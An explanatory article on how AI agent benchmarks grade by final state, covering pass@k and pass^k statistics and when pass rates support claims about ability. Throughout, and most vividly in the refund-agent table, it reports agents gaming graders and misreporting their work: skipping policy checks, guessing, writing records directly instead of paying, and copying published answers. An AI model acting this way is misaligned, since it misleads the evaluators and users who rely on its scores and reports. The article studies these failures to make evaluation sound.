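# What grading an AI agent by its final state shows, and what it cannot show about how the agent got there

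## What a final-state grader records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up records, edit files, run programs and send messages. It chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. In most agent benchmarks, a program applies that rule after the agent has stopped. The program inspects a database, a file system or the output of a test run, and returns a pass or a fail. This is called final-state grading, or outcome grading.

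A *task* is a single job with fixed starting conditions and a criterion for success. An *attempt* is one run of the agent at the task, and evaluators usually make several because model outputs vary. The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with every action, tool result and message in order (also called a transcript or trace). The *final state* is the condition of the environment when the agent stops. A *grader* assigns a mark based on some part of the trajectory or final state. It is usually code, but sometimes another language model or a person. A *pass* is an attempt that the grader marks as successful, regardless of what led to that mark, and the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that pass. These definitions largely follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, which uses "trial" for attempt and "outcome" for final state. The guide also points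 out that a score belongs to both the model and its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls.

### Why graders check the state and not the agent's report

A flight-booking agent can finish with "Your flight has been booked" whether or not the airline's database contains a reservation, which is what the customer needs. The message is only the agent's own report, so a final-state grader checks the database, although reading the message would be simpler. Agents sometimes claim actions they never carried out, and *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) includes a separate check for this in its framework for auditing how agents work. A confirmation page can also be misleading, so the graders in WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, check the back-end system to confirm that an order exists.

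State checks are also useful because code can run them repeatably and with few resources, and because they don't prescribe a method. An agent can pass with a solution the task's designers never thought of.

### A database comparison and a test run

τ-bench (tau-bench, for "tool-agent-user") is a widely used benchmark of customer-service work. A second language model plays the customer. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for the company's database. In the retail version, by the count of Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to the original, that database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has seven tools that change it and six that only read it. Grading goes like this:

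1. The conversation starts from a known copy of the database.
2. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools, and some of the calls change records.
3. The conversation ends, and the grader takes the database as it now stands.
4. The grader compares it with a target state, the one that results from a reference sequence of tool calls. If the two are equivalent, the attempt passes.

The agent need not repeat the reference calls. Any sequence that ends in an equivalent database will do.

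The telecom tasks that Barres and colleagues added use assertions, small functions that each test one condition. A task might begin with a mock phone in airplane mode, and the grader later checks whether the phone's service status reads "connected". An assertion covers only the condition its author wrote down, so it can miss an unwanted change elsewhere that a comparison of whole databases would catch.

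Accounts of τ-bench differ on what counts toward the grade besides the final database state. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluation methods, describes the grade as the database comparison plus a check that the agent told the customer certain required things, such as a price. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the coverage and difficulty of agent benchmarks, says that such extra checks exist but are left out of the main reward in most tasks. Anyone quoting a τ-bench score therefore needs to know which checks went into it. This also applies to scores from the current release, Harbor's *tau3-bench*, which has 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking service.

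SWE-bench applies the same idea to programming. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request with the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it. The agent hands in a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and which to remove. The grading script then does the following:

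1. It throws away any file changes and restores the original code.
2. It installs the project and adds the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix.
3. It applies the agent's patch, trying an automatic repair of the file if the patch does not fit.
4. It runs the tests and compares the results with two lists. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it; the PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after.

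Every test on both lists must pass, and a missing test counts as a failure. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so on a typical task one test checks whether the reported problem is fixed, and the rest check whether the patch broke something else. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature and no valid patch at all receive the same failing mark.

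Because the script begins from restored code, the patch is the only thing that survives from the attempt. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line work, makes this separation between the attempt and the grading explicit. The agent works in one container (an isolated computing environment), and at the end the system copies selected artifacts, such as database snapshots, source code, formal proofs or music scores, to a second container, where the grader runs. Anything the system does not copy cannot affect the grade. This arrangement blocks many kinds of reward hacking, which means gaining credit by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the task. It also lets the maintainers regrade old attempts after correcting a grader.

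### Same recorded state, same grade

Barres and colleagues split the state of a task into two parts. The world state is the contents of the databases. The history is a log of every action, observation and message. With that split the central fact about final-state grading takes one line. Write $h$ for a trajectory, $r(h)$ for the part of the final world state that the grader receives, and $g$ for the grader's rule. Then

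$$\text{grade}(h) = g(r(h)), \quad \text{so if } r(h_1) = r(h_2), \text{ then } \text{grade}(h_1) = \text{grade}(h_2).$$

Any two trajectories that end in the same recorded state get the same grade. The only exception is noise in the check itself, such as a test that fails at random. A stricter rule $g$ does not help, because it still receives identical inputs. To tell the trajectories apart, an evaluator has to record more of the world, which changes $r$, or read $h$.

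Some benchmarks check both the final state and the history of a run. In τ²-bench, the database comparison and the status assertions check the world state. Other available checks use the history, for instance by looking for particular tool calls in the log or by testing a statement like "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". "Final-state" therefore properly describes a check rather than a whole benchmark, since a benchmark may combine different kinds of checks.

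What goes missing from $r(h)$ follows largely from how agents act. Cao and colleagues sort actions into reads, writes and messages to the user, and only writes change the environment. That leaves a good deal with no mark in the final state:

- Reads. An agent that opens ten strangers' accounts before finding the right one leaves the database exactly as it was.
- Messages. If the agent gives the customer a wrong deadline for returns, no record changes.
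- Actions later reversed. An order cancelled by mistake and then restored may look like an order nobody touched.
- The number of tries. A call that the system rejects usually writes nothing, so one call and forty calls can end in the same place.
- Effects outside the recorded state. These include an email, a charge at an outside payment company, or (in SWE-bench) anything the agent did apart from the patch.

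A final-state grader can also easily miss whether a customer has proved their identity. Cao and colleagues place this in session state, the temporary information a system keeps during a conversation, rather than in the databases that persist afterwards.

Designers can make some of these things show up in the final state. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, does this with a set of banking tasks built on 698 internal documents. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so an agent that skips a step or takes the steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state. This method works for rules whose breach changes the data, but breaking a rule such as "confirm identity before opening the account" leaves no such trace unless someone adds a field for it.

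### Six runs of a refund agent

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived broken. She wants her 40 dollars back but does not have the order number. Shop policy requires the agent to confirm her identity, look up the order and send the money to the card she paid with. The agent has a payment tool that moves the money, writes a row in the refunds table and rejects order numbers that do not belong to her. The agent also has a general tool for editing the database.

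The grader checks that the refunds table has exactly one new row, listing the kettle order, 40 dollars, the right card and the status "processed". It is loosely modelled on an illustrative refund task in Anthropic's guide. Six runs might go as follows.

| Run | What the agent does | Refunds table at the end | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Confirms identity, looks up the order, refunds it | Expected row | Pass |
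| (b) | Skips the identity check, otherwise the same as (a) | Expected row | Pass |
| (c) | Guesses order numbers until the payment tool accepts one, which happens to be the kettle's | Expected row | Pass |
| (d) | Refunds her toaster by mistake, reverses that, then refunds the kettle | Expected row, if a reversal deletes the mistaken one | Pass if the grader compares only this table; fail if it also compares the payment log |
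| (e) | Does everything as in (a) but mistypes the card number, the last field | Row with the wrong card | Fail |
| (f) | Types the row in with the editing tool and never calls the payment tool | Expected row | Pass if the grader compares only this table; fail if it also compares the payment log, which has no entry for the refund |

The pass rate is five out of six, or 83%, if the grader leaves the payment log out of the comparison. If it includes the log, which lists every movement of money, runs (d) and (f) also fail and the rate drops to 50%, although the agent is the same. Only run (a) is what the shop would want from an employee, and the grader ranks the other runs oddly. Run (e) fails because the agent got the last field wrong, even though it followed every rule. Run (f) passes unless the comparison includes the payment log, even though the customer gets no money.

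Run (b) is a *corrupt success*, a correct final state reached while breaking a rule or misinforming the user. Run (c) is a *lucky pass*, a correct final state reached through disordered trial and error. Run (f) is an *unearned pass*, in which the agent passes without really solving the task, whether it tried to fool the grader or just picked the wrong tool.

Different runs require different changes to the grading. Besides its state check, the task in Anthropic's guide requires the transcript to contain calls to the identity and refund tools, and limits the conversation to ten turns. Runs (b) and (f) would fail the tool-call requirement, and run (c) might exceed the turn limit if the guessing went on long enough. Checking these requirements means examining the trajectory, so it counts as *process review*, the general name for any grading of the trajectory, whether by fixed rules, a model or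 people. Another way to catch run (f) is to include the payment log in the recorded state, where the missing transfer would show.

One could also log every call and compare the whole log with a reference. That would expose runs (b), (c) and (d), but the log is then effectively the trajectory. An exact comparison would also fail an honest agent that looked up the customer before the order if the reference looked up the order first.

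### Several attempts at the same task

Since results vary between attempts, benchmarks often report what happens over $k$ of them. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ pass. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k.$$

With $p$ at 75%, pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while pass@3 is about 98%. At ten attempts, pass^10 is about 6% and pass@10 is above 99.99%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions for someone to choose from, and pass^k for customer-facing agents that have to succeed every time.

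The formulas apply to one task at a time, and a benchmark's score is the average of the results. Putting the average $p$ into the formula gives a different answer. If an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time, its average pass rate is 75%. Its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, or about 56%, whereas cubing 75% gives about 42%. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that attempts are independent, which requires a fresh environment for each one, with no files or records left over from earlier runs.

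The $k$ in pass^k counts complete attempts, so run (c) counts as one passing attempt even though the agent may have guessed thirty order numbers. Repeating the task also doesn't recover anything the grader never recorded. An agent that skips the identity check every time but always refunds the right order has a pass^k of 100% for every $k$, so how much a high pass^k shows about reliability depends on what the grader compares.

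## Which claims about an agent a pass rate supports

A pass rate of 75% means that a grader accepted 75% of an agent's attempts at a set of tasks. People usually quote it to support a further claim, such as that the agent can do a kind of work or that a company can leave the work to it. Anyone using the score this way should first write down the claim, because it determines what else must be true for the score to support it. Most uses involve one of five claims, listed here roughly in order of how much additional support they need.

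| Claim | What the pass rate contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has done this once | One pass is enough | The pass reflects a real solution |
| It succeeds at this rate on these tasks | The estimate itself | The attempts are numerous and independent, and grading errors are small or cancel out |
| It succeeds every time | A ceiling, since pass^k cannot exceed the pass rate | Repeated attempts at each task show it |
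| It would succeed on similar tasks elsewhere | A starting point | The tasks represent the others, and passing them takes the capability in question |
| It works in an acceptable way | Only what the final state happens to record | A review of the trajectory finds no breach |

The same tasks can support different claims at different times. Anthropic advises teams to begin with tasks the agent mostly fails, to learn whether it can do them at all. Once the pass rate is high, teams can move the tasks to a regression suite, which checks that the agent still handles them. The pass rate there should stay near 100%. With the same tasks and grader, a 60% pass rate that showed progress in the first suite would mean in the regression suite that the agent is failing tasks it used to pass.

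### One pass

A single pass shows that an agent did a task once, provided that a positive grade truly indicates success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition *outcome validity*. The paper holds that inferring a capability from a score also requires *task validity*, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark targets.

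Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a set of checks called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found outcome flaws in seven. Benchmark builders still use the checklist; *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, reports its own design against it. Zhu and colleagues also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The original grader looked for a SLEEP command in the database log, but a command can appear in the log without running. An agent could therefore pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

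Failures tell us less about an agent's ability than genuine passes do. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agent can't do the task, and even a long run of failures may have another cause. According to Anthropic's guide, a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model is most often a sign of a broken task.

### A rate on these tasks

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that, for a fixed set of tasks, more independent attempts can make the uncertainty about the average pass rate as small as one likes. A single run leaves a lot of uncertainty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus studied 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a manually vetted version of SWE-bench, and found that the pass rate varied by up to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen (cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and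 colleagues, 2026).

More attempts do nothing about grading errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 700 pass. A tenth of the passes are unearned, which is 70 attempts, and a fifth of the failures are sound work, which is 60. The sound attempts then number 630 + 60 = 690, or 69%. The total is off by one point although 130 verdicts are wrong. With $P$ for the pass rate, $u$ for the unearned share of passes and $v$ for the sound share of failures, the share of sound work is

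$$s = P(1-u) + (1-P)\,v.$$

If $u$ is 10% and $v$ is zero, $s$ drops to 63%. If $u$ is zero and $v$ is 20%, it rises to 76%. The pass rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on sound work. Near-cancellation may satisfy someone who needs only the total. It is no help to an engineer who reads the 300 failures to find out what to fix, since 60 of them need no fixing. (Passes by luck call for a correction of their own, which the next section works out.)

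If every agent has the same $u$ and $v$, the formula rearranges to $s = v + (1-u-v)P$. As long as $u+v$ is below 100%, pass rates then rank the agents in the same order as their sound shares, though the gaps between sound shares are smaller, here by 30%. If the error rates differ, the order can change. Suppose a second agent passes 66% of its attempts, with 2% of its passes unearned and again 20% of its failures sound. Its sound share is about 71.5%, which is higher than the first agent's even though its pass rate is lower. Error rates can differ like this when one agent exploits the grader more readily, or when the tests reject one agent's sound solutions more often because of how it solves problems.

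In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited passes on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of 480 attempts (59%) and Kimi K2.6 passed 211 of 480 (44%). The researchers judged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its answer. Subtracting those passes lowers the rates to 21% and 13%. GPT-5.5 still leads, but by about 7 points rather than 15. These adjusted rates don't count any sound work in the failed attempts.

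An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%, so the pass rates did not rank the two by ability. By Zhu and colleagues' count, the customer in 38% of the tasks asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for those tasks is an unchanged database, so the agent that returned empty responses passed all of them.

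### Success every time

The pass rate is an average over tasks, so very different agents can have the same one. An agent that always passes half its tasks and passes each of the others 50% of the time averages 75%, as does an agent with a 75% chance of passing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | (100% + 6.25%) / 2 ≈ 53% | 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% |
| pass^10 | about 50% | about 6% |
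| pass@4 | about 97% | about 99.6% |

Agent A has a core of tasks that a user can delegate without checking the results, if the user knows which tasks they are, while Agent B has no such tasks. An evaluator who runs each task once cannot tell the two agents apart, because both pass about three quarters of the tasks.

An agent with pass rate $P$ has a pass^k between $P^k$ and $P$. It is $P^k$ if the agent has the same chance of passing every task, and $P$ if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. At a 75% pass rate, pass^4 can be anywhere from 32% to 75%, but at 99% it must fall between 96% and 99%, so the pass rate nearly determines it.

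Real agents tend to be more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and succeeded on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 combinations of scenario and persona. The agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time. Its results varied on the other 16, yet the benchmark's overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

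Passing all $k$ trials does not prove that an agent will pass every time, however large $k$ is. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row about a third of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that evaluators should measure reliability separately from average success. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide it into four dimensions with twelve measures between them:

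- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task agree in their outcome, in the kinds and order of actions, and in cost.
- Robustness: how much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher on successes than on failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how serious the breaches are.

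The paper's measure of outcome consistency gives a task with observed pass rate $p$ a score of $(2p-1)^2$ and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Using the true pass rates, agent A gets 0.50 and agent B gets 0.25. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, an agent that passes every task 10% of the time gets 0.64, well above both. The measure is therefore less independent of accuracy than it was meant to be, and it should be reported alongside pass^k. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five attempts per task, pure coin flips score 0.20 on average.

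Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and on 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline set, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration (the match between confidence and success rate) and safety improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones on it, though weak models may be consistent partly because they fail regularly. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent harness each. The researchers also set sampling temperature to zero where they could, which they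 acknowledge may overstate the reliability of agents tuned for accuracy. The conference version is the better one to quote, because readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation of an earlier preprint.

One objection is that measuring reliability becomes redundant as models improve, since an agent that never fails is trivially consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy, but reply that harder benchmarks keep replacing the solved ones, so scores stay in the range where reliability can vary. Their reply holds only as long as that continues. On a benchmark where agents pass 99% of attempts, repeated runs add little, although rewording the instructions might still expose a weakness. Rabanser and colleagues also agree with a second objection, that consistency isn't always desirable because a brainstorming tool ought to give different answers, and they leave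 it to users to drop the measures that conflict with their purpose.

### Similar tasks elsewhere

Moving from the benchmark to other tasks brings in a second source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate it from run-to-run noise. For $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each, the variance of the measured pass rate as an estimate for the wider population is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{B + W/N}{M},$$

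where $B$ is the variance of the true pass probabilities between tasks, and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the noise of a single attempt. Take 100 tasks. With one attempt each, the standard error is 4.3 points for both agent A and agent B. With ten attempts each it is 2.7 points for A and 1.4 for B. With unlimited attempts B's falls to zero and A's stays at 2.5, because A's result depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happened to include. Only more tasks can reduce that. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Where they aren't, Milletarì and Kundu warn, more attempts "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

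A representative sample still tells little if the agent passed by a route that exists only in the benchmark. Task validity is the condition at stake here, and Zhu and colleagues found it broken in seven of their ten benchmarks. The empty-response agent on τ-bench is their main example, since it passed without any knowledge of ticket rules. (Their list of findings also charges this flaw to outcome checks, so the line between the two conditions is not sharp.)

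Shao and colleagues argue more broadly, under the name *protocol validity*, that a score supports a claim about a capability only while that capability is needed to earn the score. What the agent can look up, which files it can read and what feedback it gets are all part of the test. One task was to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The best one is publicly documented, and the agent submitted it with no sign of an independent search and got full marks. In a probe that Shao and colleagues built themselves, a program generated data in which causes always came before effects in the list of variables. Limiting each variable's possible causes to earlier ones raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, but this trick is useless on data in any other order. Neither shortcut requires breaking a rule, but even ordinary search or caching can invalidate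 a measurement if the benchmark is meant to measure something else.

They measure the inflation as the *Mislead gap*, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In five cases with a usable comparison, the gap ran from 0.447 to 1.00. These cases show how large the inflation can get, but not how common it is. In the wider audit of 2,385 attempts, the share with a supported finding ranged from 0% to 67.0% depending on the benchmark, and for five benchmarks the attempts were already under suspicion. Protocol validity also covers only scores that are too high, not scores that are too low. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, so an agent could fail them despite having the capability that passing required. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this understated one agent's performance on the browser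 tasks by 28 percentage points.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example of a claim with its limits attached. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has skilled people do most of its tasks to learn how long each takes. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success probability against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR spells out several things that a two-hour horizon does not mean:

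- That the agent can work alone for two hours. The figure measures difficulty in human time, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete.
- That it can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
- That it matches a professional's two hours. The comparison is with someone new to the project, and agents do worse on messier work.

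METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

*Beyond pass@1* objects that a 50% horizon cannot distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one. METR partly answers this for GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore reflects both which tasks it can do and chance variation between attempts, a mixture that the horizon alone would not have shown.

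### An acceptable way of working

A benchmark can satisfy both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions and still pass the refund agent that never confirmed the customer's identity. The agent sent the money to the right card, so the pass is correct, and finding the order took skill. The benchmark is flawed only if it counts following policy as part of the capability. Showing that the agent works acceptably requires a different measure, such as a *gated pass rate*, the share of attempts that pass both the final-state check and every process check.

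The safety measures of Rabanser and colleagues are one attempt to supply the missing evidence. A language model checks each τ-bench trajectory for breaches of constraints such as identity verification and correct refund amounts. Recent frontier models broke far fewer constraints than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common breach. Errors by the judging model affect these results, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The combined safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a breach and its average severity, on a scale where a minor breach weighs 0.25 and a grave one 1.0. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average so that the average doesn't hide rare but severe breaches, but multiplying probability by severity still hides some of them. An agent with a minor breach in one task out of ten scores 0.975, and so does an agent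 with a grave breach in one task out of forty. To tell these agents apart, a reader needs the probability and severity separately.

Few recorded passes come with evidence for several premises at once. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. For each pass, they checked whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced it from the saved output, whether the answer came from traceable computation, whether the agent's closing report was true, and whether five runs stayed in the same score band. Nineteen passes, or 22.6%, met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and instability was the main reason for rejection. Rejected passes may still be genuine. A pass is also rejected when nobody can rerun the grader offline. And if an agent solves a task only some of the time, a genuine solution fails the stability check,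 although it would fully support the claim that the agent has done the task once.

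## Estimating what chance and repeated attempts add to a score

An agent can pass a task it has no idea how to do if there are only a few options to pick from, or if it gets enough tries. The grader need not be faulty for this to happen, since the final state really is the right one. How much luck adds depends on how the evaluation is set up, and an evaluator can calculate or measure most of it:

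1. Run an agent that cannot do the tasks, such as one that picks at random or does nothing, and record its pass rate. This is the guess rate.
2. Work out the pass rate of a single attempt from all the attempts made. If the published score counts the best of several attempts, compare the two.
3. Find out how many answers the agent could submit within one attempt and what it saw after each. Then rerun some tasks with that feedback switched off.

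### A guess within one attempt

Suppose 100 customers each want a refund for one of their four orders, and the agent has one chance to pick the right order. It passes 40 tasks. Let $P$ be the pass rate, $c$ the share of tasks on which the agent knows the answer, and $g$ its chance of guessing right on the others. Then

$$P = c + (1-c)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{P-g}{1-g}.$$

With $P$ at 40% and $g$ at 25%, $c$ is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. The agent knew the answer on 20 tasks, guessed on the other 80 and got 20 of those right. Half of its 40 passes were lucky guesses, but the formula doesn't show which ones. The correction also raises the standard error of the score from 4.9 points to 6.5.

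If the number of options varies between tasks, the evaluator should correct each task's score separately and then average the results, as *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, does. A pass scores 1. A failure scores −1 on a task with two options and −1/3 on a task with four, so random guessing averages zero on either kind of task. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests the understanding of industrial machines, also checks its guess rates by running a simple baseline that is not a language model. The baseline should score about zero after correction. It scored 4.3%, −0.2% and 6.2% on the first three levels of difficulty, and *FactoryBench* traced the 6.2% to a question template that accepted too wide a range of answers.

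The formula assumes that an agent either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options, and agents often do neither. If the refund agent can always rule out one of the four orders, its chance of guessing correctly is a third, and the corrected score falls from 20% to 10%. Whether ruling out an order deserves some credit depends on what the score is for. An agent can also guess worse than chance, for example if it always favours the latest order and customers rarely mean that one. The formula then understates what the agent knows.

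The score expected from guessing can depend on how the guesser guesses. In the malware questions of *CyberSOCEval* (2025), the correct answer is a set drawn from nine options. A guesser that first picks at random how many options to tick gets 0.63% of the questions right, while one that always ticks one option gets 4.3%.

For most agent tasks $g$ is close to zero, because random edits to a program almost never fix a bug. The exceptions are yes-or-no decisions and tasks where the right action is to do nothing, like many of τ-bench's airline tasks. If we use the empty-response agent's 38% on the airline tasks as the guess rate, the GPT-4o agent's score falls from 35% to about −5%. The correction is misleading here because the GPT-4o agent often acted when it was unsure, so doing nothing is a poor model of its guesses. For these tasks it is better to print the empty-response agent's score next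 to the real agent's, and to report separately on the tasks that the empty-response agent passes.

Repeating a task exposes guessing if the guesses vary between attempts. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that someone guessing at random among five options gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million times. They get six or more right about 0.6% of the time. But an agent that always refuses will be right every time on a task where refusal is correct, and repeating the task won't reveal that it never looked at the case.

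### The best of several independent attempts

An agent that passes a task 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing it at least once in 50 attempts, according to the pass@k formula, $1-(1-p)^k$. Someone who sees only the 92% might think the agent is good.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting the observed pass rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most evaluators now use. Run $n$ attempts at a task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $m$ that pass. Then

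$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no pass. With one pass in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, since half of all groups of five include the successful attempt. The naive formula gives $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. The binomial coefficients get very large, so the usual code multiplies the terms $1-k/i$ for $i$ from $n-m+1$ to $n$ and subtracts the product from one. For pass^k, *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, uses $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of groups in which every attempt passes.

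Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of $k$ samples. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with one sample per problem. With 100 samples and the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, the extra samples therefore added about 7 points rather than 40. Chen and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature (a setting for how much outputs vary) rises with $k$. For one of their models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a pass@1 and a pass@100 from the same paper may describe differently configured systems.

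Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran a coding agent 250 times on each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. The share of issues solved at least once, which they call *coverage*, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best published system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Many issues had a chance at or near zero of being solved on any given attempt, so no realistic number of retries would help. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Small Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries each.

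Attempts beyond the first few add little on such a set. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which reanalyses the same runs, fits the unsolved share with a power law whose exponent is 0.12, so doubling the number of attempts removes only about 8% of the issues still unsolved. The analysis covers 266 of the 300 issues and leaves out 34 whose tests do not always give the same result for the same patch. Such inconsistency matters more when the best of many attempts is kept. A test that wrongly accepts a bad patch 1% of the time hardly affects a pass rate from single attempts, but it has a 92% chance of producing at least one false pass over 250 attempts.

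Coverage is useful only if someone can find the right answer among the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct solve mathematics problems, for which there is usually no program to check the answer. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, when a majority vote or a scoring model selected the answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

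The other paper turned retrying into a control. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval with baselines that had almost no design at all:

- Retry: call the model again, up to five times, if the program fails the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming: the same, but raise the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
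- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. The papers that proposed them credited features like reflection and debugging without testing whether retrying would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy and want evaluations to control for cost. They acknowledge that the elaborate methods may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. The control is as useful there as on HumanEval. Evaluators can let the plain model retry on the same budget as the new agent, and credit the agent's design only with the difference in accuracy.

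Some evaluations still count a task as solved if any run solved it. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran three agent designs with GPT-5, three times each, on 30 capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a web application and find a secret string. All three designs solved 19 of the 30 challenges in at least one run, as did Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on Opus 4.5. The researchers published how many challenges each design solved once, twice and three times, so readers can work out the other scores.

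| Design | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | All three runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor only | 50% | 58% | 63% | 40% |
| Executor and evaluator | 56% | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 59% | 62% | 63% | 53% |
| Claude Code | 63% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

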